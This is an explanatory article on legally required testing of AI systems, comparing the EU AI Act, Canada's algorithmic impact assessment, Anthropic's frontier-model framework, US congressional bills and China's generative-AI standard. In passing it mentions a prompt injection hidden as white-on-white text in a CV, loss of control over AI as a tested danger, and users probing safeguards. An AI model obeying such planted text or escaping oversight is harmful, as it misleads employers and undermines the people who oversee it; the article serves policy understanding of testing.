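# Mandatory Testing of AI Systems Before and After Release, and How to Match Tests to Risk

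## What it means to require tests of an AI system

A testing mandate is a legal duty to test an AI system, or to have someone else test it, before release, after release or both. Governments have imposed such duties since about 2019. Early mandates covered narrow uses, such as automated decisions by public agencies or hiring by private employers. Newer ones also cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Laws differ greatly in what they count as a test. One government requires a completed questionnaire, another requires a statistical comparison of men and women, and a third requires a yearly outside audit of a company's safety procedures.

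### Models, systems, tests and audits

An AI model is a trained program that takes an input, such as a page of text, and returns an output. An AI system is the product built around the model, including its software, its users and its purpose. In a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, the model reads a CV and returns a score. The system also includes the web form that collects the CVs, the rule that sends only the top scorers to a recruiter, the recruiter, and the job the employer wants to fill. Testing the model alone could show whether it scores two CVs differently when only the name changes, but not how many women reach the recruiter, because that depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off. However, one general-purpose model can be used in thousands of systems, and a test of any single system may miss a dangerous ability that all of them share.

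Testing means running a model or system on chosen inputs and measuring the outputs. Auditing is broader. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define it as the systematic evaluation of a system, often to determine whether it meets criteria fixed in advance, and an auditor may rely on documents and records as well as tests. The difference matters when reading a statute. Two California laws of September 2026 define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An auditor could presumably complete one without running the model. The "bias audit" in hiring law, by contrast, is mostly a test, because it centers on calculating selection rates.

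A pre-deployment test takes place before release or first use. A recurring test takes place again afterwards, on a fixed schedule or when something changes. Cen and Alur make a related distinction between prospective audits, which look at a system before deployment or on cases that have not yet arisen, and retrospective audits, which look at its past behaviour. A recurring test can be either. Checking a hiring system's results for last year's applicants is retrospective, while testing an updated version on invented CVs is prospective.

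### Risk, false alarms and misses

Risk combines how severe a harm would be with how likely it is. The simplest way is to multiply the two, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths gives an expected toll of five. But few people would treat that gamble as equal to five certain deaths, and for a new technology the probability is usually a guess. Legislators therefore tend to sort systems into broad risk levels, as the EU's AI Act does with four, or to set a severity threshold. The current American state bills on the most capable models set a threshold. They define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks for such models by the Washington think tank CSIS.

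A test can also fail a sound system (a false alarm) or pass a faulty one (a miss). Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hiring tools on the market discriminate, and that a test misses 20% of the bad tools and raises a false alarm on 10% of the good ones. It flags 80 bad tools and 90 good ones, so more than half of the flagged tools don't discriminate, while 20 that do stay on sale. A stricter pass mark would catch some of those 20 but would also raise more false alarms. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test or more data.

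Whether it is worse to pass a bad system or fail a good one is partly a legal question. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the ranking tool is fair, a regulator has to gather evidence against it, so limited data favours the vendor. The same data would keep the tool off the market if the law presumed it unfair until shown otherwise.

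### The seven parts of a testing mandate

Any testing mandate has seven parts: the trigger, the protocol, the pass mark, the tester, the timing, the consequence of failing, and the rule on disclosure. If a statute omits one of these, someone else has to decide it, often the company being tested.

The trigger is the fact that brings a system under the mandate. For the ranking tool, the obvious trigger is its use in deciding who gets a job. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among its high-risk uses. In other laws the trigger depends on the developer or the model, and may be the developer's revenue or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The Illinois law of 2026 applies to developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a twenty-person firm selling the ranking tool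 would fall outside it no matter how many applicants the tool rejected. The wording of a use trigger also matters. Colorado's 2026 statute covers technology that helps to "materially influence" a "consequential decision", according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), which quotes the bill. A vendor whose tool only ranks CVs and leaves the choice to a person might argue that the tool does not materially influence the decision.

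The protocol is the set procedure for what the tester measures and on what data. If 1,000 men and 500 women apply, and the tool passes 200 of the men and 70 of the women to the recruiter, the selection rates are 20% and 14%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. Even this simple calculation requires many decisions, such as whether the applicants should come from this employer or from several, and how to handle people who did not state their sex. Some protocols do not measure outputs. The impact assessment at the centre of Canada's directive is a questionnaire, with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation by Cen and Alur's count, although the directive has separate testing and monitoring requirements.

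The pass mark is technically part of the protocol, but it is worth treating separately because two laws can require the same measurement and set different pass marks. The ranking tool fails if the pass mark is 0.80 but passes if it is 0.65. A law may also require only that someone calculate the ratio, without setting a pass mark.

Who does the testing is a separate choice. Cen and Alur distinguish an internal auditor, who belongs to the organisation, from an external auditor, whom the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor, whom it does not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist. These terms are used more loosely in statutes. The developer retains the "third party" in the Illinois law, so Cen and Alur would call it an external auditor. For the ranking tool, the three types would be the vendor's own data scientists, a consultancy the vendor hires, and a labour inspector. Each needs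 some access to the tool, and Cen and Alur argue that the minimum should be black-box access, meaning that the tester can submit any CV and read the score without seeing the program inside.

A testing requirement also covers timing. The employer might need a result before first use, every year after that, and again whenever the vendor changes the model. A yearly test in January provides little information about a version the vendor ships in March. The data can also become outdated even if the software hasn't changed, for instance when the employer starts recruiting in another country.

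Failing a required test can lead to a fine, a duty to repair and retest, a ban on sale, or nothing. A law can penalise an employer for skipping the test but not for a bad result, in which case the employer with the 0.70 ratio may keep using the tool (though it may have trouble under ordinary discrimination law). By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has proposed that government should block or reverse the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, if it does not meet high safety standards. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one of California's auditing bills by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the proposal.

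Disclosure rules determine who sees the result. The ranking tool's ratio could go only to the regulator, to employers considering the tool, to rejected applicants, or onto a public register. Companies usually resist wider disclosure, citing trade secrecy. Redaction is a common compromise, and Illinois will require developers to publish redacted audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

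### Three kinds of test

A bias audit checks whether a system's results differ between groups of people. It is meant to catch discrimination, which is hard to see from any single decision. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and the company's own analysis later confirmed a disparity, as the California committee recounts.

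A robustness check tests whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, degraded or chosen to make it fail. It is meant to catch failures that could occur in use, whether by accident or through an attack. For the ranking tool, a tester might submit a badly scanned CV, or a CV with white-on-white text instructing the model to rank this applicant first.

A safety evaluation tests whether a general-purpose model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause severe harm. Amodei lists four things to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The ranking tool would hardly need such a test, but the general-purpose model it is built on might.

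### Where the idea came from

Drug approval is the older model for testing before sale. In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and amendments in 1962 also required proof that it worked. Aircraft certification similarly starts with approval of the design, followed by inspections throughout the aircraft's working life. Amodei draws on both comparisons and names the Federal Aviation Administration as the agency to copy. Financial auditing is the model for using outside examiners and for overseeing them. Cen and Alur credit the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with making financial audits common as a tool against fraud, and note that a dedicated board oversees auditors in the United States.

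Audits of algorithms date back to at least the 1980s, when one showed that the flight-booking program American Airlines supplied to other carriers listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the practice before Congress as the competitive reason for building the system, according to the California committee, and rules against it followed.

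Legal mandates for AI came much later. Cen and Alur list the early ones, and CSIS traces the American frontier-model bills up to June 2026.

- 2019: Canada told federal institutions to complete an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production.
- 2021: New York City passed a law requiring yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools.
- 2022: The EU's Digital Services Act required yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines.
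- August 2024: The EU's AI Act entered into force, with duties phased in over several years.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the first of the state's frontier-model bills.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks and leaves outside audits optional.
- December 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, on similar lines.
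- May 2026: Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act weeks before it was due to take effect and put a lighter law in its place, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reported.
- June 2026: A US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- July 2026: Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's briefing.
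- July 2026: The EU postponed most of its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, dates that appear in Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
- September 2026: California enacted its two auditing laws, which include a register of AI auditors due by January 2029.
- November 2026: Australia's prime minister announced legislation that would make frontier developers allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

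Many of the heavier duties on this list had not taken effect by December 2026. The Illinois audits start in January 2028, and Australia had announced a law but not passed it. Most of the evidence about how mandates work in practice therefore comes from the older, narrower ones.

### Four views

People who work on these laws mostly hold one of four views about how to fill in the seven parts, or some mixture of them. The first is that a system's use should decide its tests, so a hiring tool and a spam filter would face different duties even if they share a model. The second is that the most capable models should have to pass a test before release, whatever their eventual use. The third is that developers should design the tests and outsiders should verify them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach. The fourth is that testing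 should stay voluntary.

Singer and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" relevant to the choice between them. Because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for better evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

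## The view that the use of a system should decide its tests

The EU's AI Act and Canada's directive on automated decisions in its federal government, two of the most detailed AI regimes, base a system's tests mainly on its use.

### Why the use matters

If face-matching software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every thousand, about one stranger in a thousand could unlock a phone that uses it, which most owners would probably accept. If police use the same software at a station to compare 50,000 travellers a day with a photo of one wanted man, it will flag about 50 innocent people daily. The harm is very different even though the error rate is the same. The AI Act's high-risk list likewise includes remote biometric identification but leaves out software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

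It is also hard to design a good test without knowing the use. A tester has to decide whose data to run, which errors count and how many are too many. For the CV-ranking tool, the tester would use job applicants' data and count the rejection of a qualified applicant as a serious error. If a shop used the same model to sort customer complaints, the tester would need different data and could tolerate far more mistakes, so any single pass mark for the model would be too lax for hiring or too strict for complaints.

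A trigger based on use also covers simple technology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts rule-based programs and ordinary statistical regressions as automated decision systems. A simple formula that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits can do as much damage as an advanced model that makes the same mistake, but a trigger based on training compute would miss the formula.

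EU legislators took a similar view. They classed a stand-alone system as high-risk if its intended purpose posed a great enough risk of harm, judged by severity and probability together, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under this approach, most software is exempt from testing duties, which keeps costs down and lets regulators concentrate on a few uses.

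### How the AI Act sorts systems

The act has four classes. The top class is prohibited practices, such as using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in school (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

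High-risk systems come next, and there are two ways into this class. One is through product law: the AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside safety check. The other is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
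- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and elections

The next class down covers systems with disclosure duties. A chatbot, for example, must make clear that it is a machine. All other systems are in the lowest class and have no testing duties under the act.

The CV-ranking tool falls under employment. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that scores applicants on their personal histories almost certainly does. A vendor might hope to avoid Colorado's law by arguing that the tool "only ranks", but the same argument is therefore unlikely to work in Europe.

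### What the provider has to test

Three articles contain the main testing duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. It must then test the system before sale, using metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the intended purpose. This testing can include trials in real-world conditions.

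Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and to reflect the setting where customers will use the system. A vendor that trained its ranking tool on American CVs would have to ask whether it can read Spanish ones. The provider also has to examine its data for bias and correct what it finds. A check for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts, so the 2026 amendments restate an exception in a new Article 4a. A provider may use such data if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The exception now extends to systems outside the high-risk class and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, although it doesn't oblige any of them to look for bias.

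Under Article 15, a system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider states the accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also withstand input errors and deliberate attacks, such as hidden text in a CV.

None of these articles sets a numerical pass mark. The vendor could set its own at an impact ratio of 0.80, or argue for 0.70 or a different measure of bias. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, the provider has to choose its own numbers and defend them if an authority asks.

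### Who checks the result

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the European procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Article 43 determines whether the provider can do this alone or must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
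|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, with the AI requirements added to the check | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires, under AI rules that the Commission still has to write | 2 August 2028 |

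The ranking tool's vendor would therefore assess its own product. So would the makers of systems that score loan applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims, unless the system also used biometrics in one of the listed ways. For seven of the eight areas, the EU regime is closer to a documented self-declaration, with fines if the declaration is wrong, than to the pre-market approval people sometimes call it.

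The product route involves more outside checking, but some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer with AI in its product may do this only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement.

The July amendments made the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, responsible for pre-market assessments and tests of certain high-risk systems that need an outside check. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, and the provider pays for it.

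This power seems narrow. For systems built on the company's own model, the amendments exclude AI in regulated products, and within Annex III only biometric systems can require a notified body. If a chatbot company used its own model to build an emotion-recognition tool for shops, the AI Office could be responsible for the pre-market check. If it built a CV-ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise the company, but the company would still carry out its own assessment of the tool.

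### Why the dates moved

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 and the product duties a year later. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals, the regulation's introductory notes, that they delayed the duties because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the act depends on. The Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in 2023 for a set of standards by April 2025, but they missed that date.

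Under this regime, a biometric provider must go to a notified body if the standards it would apply are late, and so must a manufacturer that hoped to rely on standards for its product. This sends more work to outside assessors while member states are still appointing them. Providers that assess themselves have no agreed measure of whether their systems are accurate or robust enough.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that Annex III duties apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and Council instead chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will now start whether or not the standards exist by then.

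The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market when the duties begin needs to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then may keep selling units of the same type and model. The ranking tool's vendor could launch in November 2027 and sell the unchanged tool to private employers indefinitely without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

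As a result, there is no record yet of how the EU's high-risk tests perform when they are legally required. Claims that they catch dangerous systems or burden harmless ones are still predictions.

### Canada's scored levels

Canada has more experience with use-based rules, although only for its own federal institutions. Its directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as granting a benefit. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The directive has no list of high-risk uses.

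The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, up from the 51 and 34 that Cen and Alur counted in 2024. The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw score. A final score of up to 25% of the 169 points is Level I, 26–50% is Level II, 51–75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

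Suppose a department plans a tool that recommends whether to approve disability benefits. The last column shows invented scores for it.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Benefits tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

A score of 92 out of 169 is 54%, or Level III. If the department earns 58 mitigation points, which is 75% of the maximum, it gets no deduction and the tool stays at Level III.

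Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. If by then the department has consulted more of the people affected and improved its audit trail, it might earn 62 mitigation points, just over the 80% threshold. The deduction then lowers the tool's score from 92 to 78.2, or 46%, and it drops to Level II.

The level mostly affects the scrutiny around the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, Level I needs no peer review. Levels II and III need at least one outside expert, and Level IV needs at least two experts and two independent reports. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch. Under the 2023 text of the directive, which the government amended in June 2025, a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV but not below. Under those rules,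 the four extra mitigation points would have allowed the benefits tool to decide cases with no direct human involvement.

Departments have to test and monitor outcomes at every level, so a higher score means more people check the work, but it doesn't necessarily change the tests. The EU's approach is less graduated, because all high-risk systems face the same basic requirements and most other systems face none.

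The scoring weights are also open to argument. Data questions carry slightly more points than impact questions. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision type, but zero elsewhere, would reach only 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. Severe consequences alone therefore can't put a system in the top half of the scale, although no real system would score zero on everything else.

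### A chatbot has no single use

This view is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because a company that sells a chatbot doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen tenants.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) hold providers to what they tell customers. A system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows recruiters using the product. If a customer turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV-ranking tool, the customer takes on the provider's duties.

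This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but the customer may not be able to do the testing. The July amendments oblige the original provider to provide documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But this obligation does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general-purpose systems therefore have a good reason to exclude high-risk uses, and a small firm that ignores the exclusion would have to assess a model it knows little about.

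Harm from a use that no provider intends is a harder problem. One member state asked the Commission to consider a ban on AI systems intended to develop malware. The Commission replied that existing EU law seemed to cover the risk, and marked the issue for monitoring. Such a ban would not cover a general coding model, because its maker intends it for ordinary programming.

The EU has in effect accepted this point. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and its new ban on sexual deepfakes doesn't depend only on a system's purpose. A provider may not sell an image generator if sexual deepfakes are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards against them are inadequate. Someone has to test what the system can do to find out whether the ban applies. So the use-based view works well for harms that come from the job an organisation gives a system, but less well for harms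 that come from an ability anyone can misuse.

### Developers classify their own systems

Under both regimes, the organisation that would have to meet the testing requirements makes the first decision about which of them apply. A European provider judges for itself whether its system is high-risk, and a Canadian department fills in its own questionnaire. Both have an incentive to understate the risk. Under the Canadian instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question are also supposed to choose the option with the lowest score, so a poorly understood system can look safer than a well-understood one.

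Defenders of self-classification can reply that regulators couldn't examine every system, and that the organisation knows its system best. On this argument, the organisation can classify its own system as long as others can check its judgement. A European provider that uses the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasons before sale, and national authorities can demand to see them. It must also enter the system in the EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but by March 2026 the Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) had restored it in a simplified form, which the final law kept. In Canada, peer reviewers begin by checking the department's answers and stop if the impact level looks wrong.

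These checks miss the cases where a mistake matters most. Level I systems get no peer review, so no reviewer sees a system that a department has wrongly placed there. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload at Level I, with a raw score of 30. That may well be correct, but to find out, an outsider would have to read and challenge the answers, which publication at least makes possible. The European equivalent depends on national authorities with enough staff to go through the register, and member states were still designating theirs in May 2026. Random checks of systems in the lowest class would be a fairly cheap improvement.

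### Lists go out of date

A list of uses reflects what legislators worried about when they wrote it. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its lists every year, but the first review missed its August 2025 deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*). The Commission published the review in May 2026 and listed several possible gaps. For example, Annex III doesn't clearly cover tenant screening, and most mental-health chatbots and AI companions fall outside it. But the Commission concluded that it was too early to change anything because the high-risk rules had not yet started to apply.

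Of 547 responses from companies, researchers and others, only around 20% suggested additions to Annex III or raised the question of new areas. This suggests that most were satisfied with the list, but the support is weaker than it looks because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

The reply to this objection is that lists can change faster than they have so far. The Commission may add a use to Annex III without a new act of Parliament if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. Legislators can also move quickly when they want to. In March 2026 the Commission told a member of Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, and by July the law covered them. Canada has revised its questionnaire repeatedly since 2019 (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm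 Has Evolved*).

Still, the Commission's power to add uses has limits. A companion chatbot arguably belongs to none of the eight areas, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas themselves until August 2028. The Commission also looks for demonstrable harm before acting. For its first review, it searched an OECD database of 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025, but the summaries were often too short to classify. Waiting for evidence of harm can work for tenant screening, where mistakes are frequent and each affects a single household, so evidence builds up over time. It is much less suited to rare disasters, because there may be no clear evidence until one happens.

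## The view that the most capable models should pass a test before release

People who favour approval before release want to guard against rare disasters by testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, whatever their eventual use, and letting government stop a release that looks too risky. Testing before release matters because some releases can't be undone. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy.

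### Why Amodei now wants binding tests

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei concedes to critics of regulation that regulators often lack the information they need, and that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the worst risks would take or how to test for them. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements could direct as much as 95% of compliance effort to things that hardly mattered and still miss some of the biggest risks. It therefore backed disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, hoping they would help legislators target a stricter law later. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a 2024 passage in which the company still thought it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today".

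By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The company said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and by May it had limited the model's release, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recounts. Amodei thinks biological risks may come soon, followed shortly by serious risks from AI acting on its own. The essay has direct evidence for the risk of cyberattacks, but its case for the other risks is mostly a forecast.

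Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. A manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers, and Amodei wants a similar agency for frontier models. The comparison is also an argument for compulsory tests. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that testing under its own policy was insufficient because it relied on the decisions of single private companies, and that a trusted regime would have to apply to every frontier developer.

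### What the proposal requires

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay, mainly for the US federal government. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company with $50 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending would be exempt even if its model were very large. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on abilities might work better.

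Developers would have to test for the four dangers that Amodei names: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Discrimination is not on the list, so the framework would not catch a CV-ranking tool that rejects qualified women. A government that adopted the framework would still need rules for particular uses.

The developer would publish its results whenever it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones or had materially weaker safeguards. It would also publish a report on its overall risks every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

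Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. The developer would give the evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models, and would answer reasonable questions. The evaluator would then publish a review of the latest risk report, assessing whether the reasoning was rigorous and the redactions appropriate, and stating whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk.

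On blocking, the essay is firmer than the framework. Amodei writes that government should have the power to block or deter a release, while Anthropic offers legislators a range of options. In the most developed one, an agency reads the published reports and can act if it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
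- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

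This is weaker than aircraft certification. An airliner can't carry passengers until the authority certifies it, whereas nobody has to approve a new model under the framework. A developer could publish its test results and launch the same day, and the evaluator's next review might come months later. That may be good enough for a model on the company's own servers, but it is a serious gap for a model with published weights, because a later order to withdraw it would achieve little. Legislators who want the certainty of aircraft certification would have to require an evaluation of each new model before launch.

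### Bills in the US Congress

Some legislators wanted compulsory federal testing before Amodei did. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those who released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

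The bill has no pass mark. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could release the system anyway. Within 360 days, the department would use what it had learned to recommend permanent rules, including licensing requirements. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, called the bill "an exciting step" despite a handful of small problems.

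Later proposals are tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to aviation regulation, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive of the three.

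The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly opinion has moved. When its sponsors introduced it in July, the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), listed audits, risk-management frameworks and incident reports, but no power to block a model. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing legislation to require independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

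Government could also use its buying power instead of a ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to pass a federal security review before release to remain eligible for government contracts, Index.vn reports. This would put the most pressure on companies that sell a lot to government, and hardly any on a foreign developer that sells nothing to it.

### China's assessment before launch

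China already has an approval regime for generative AI services, although its tests mostly concern the content that models produce. The main rules date from 2023, and the current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out the practical details. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, a service must meet the standard's pass marks when it files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

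The Standardization Administration of China's standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), mainly targets services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medical information.

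The company builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. Testers then draw random samples from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

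For the largest question bank, people check the answers to one sample, and software such as keyword filters checks another. The third bank is meant to catch models that pass the other tests by refusing too many questions, and it includes questions about China's political system and history. For training data, reviewers examine at least 4,000 random items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company must also repeat its safety assessment after an important update.

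A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to catch common faults. A model whose long-run rate of acceptable answers is 88% would have about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% mark. But a model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, and working instructions for a weapon would count as one failure, the same as a rude remark about an occupation. None of the 31 categories directly measures whether a model can break into computers, escape its developer's control or automate AI research.

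It is also unclear how strictly the authorities apply all this. The detailed test methods are in an appendix "for reference". CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which all develop AI models.

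Still, the Chinese standard shows that a government can set numerical pass marks for generative AI without halting its industry. China could set them because a person can read an answer and decide whether it is defamatory, which is much easier than deciding whether a model might escape control. The standard also shows that an approval test can become political, since one of the listed risks is harming the national image. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block models to the four named dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

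### Aircraft have agreed standards and models don't

AI testing lacks the settled methods used for aircraft and drugs. Engineers can estimate the greatest load a wing will meet in service, and regulators require the wing to carry one and a half times as much. Drug trials compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a rival proposal from OpenAI, points out that AI testers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself. There are no agreed methods even for measuring cyber and biological abilities.

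The same criticism applies to Anthropic's plan. Its pass mark is the absence of a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and two competent evaluators could disagree about what is significant. The comparison with aviation is also weak because a model, unlike a wing, has to withstand people who may try thousands of prompts to get round its safeguards. Users can also connect a model to new tools after its release, giving it abilities that nobody tested.

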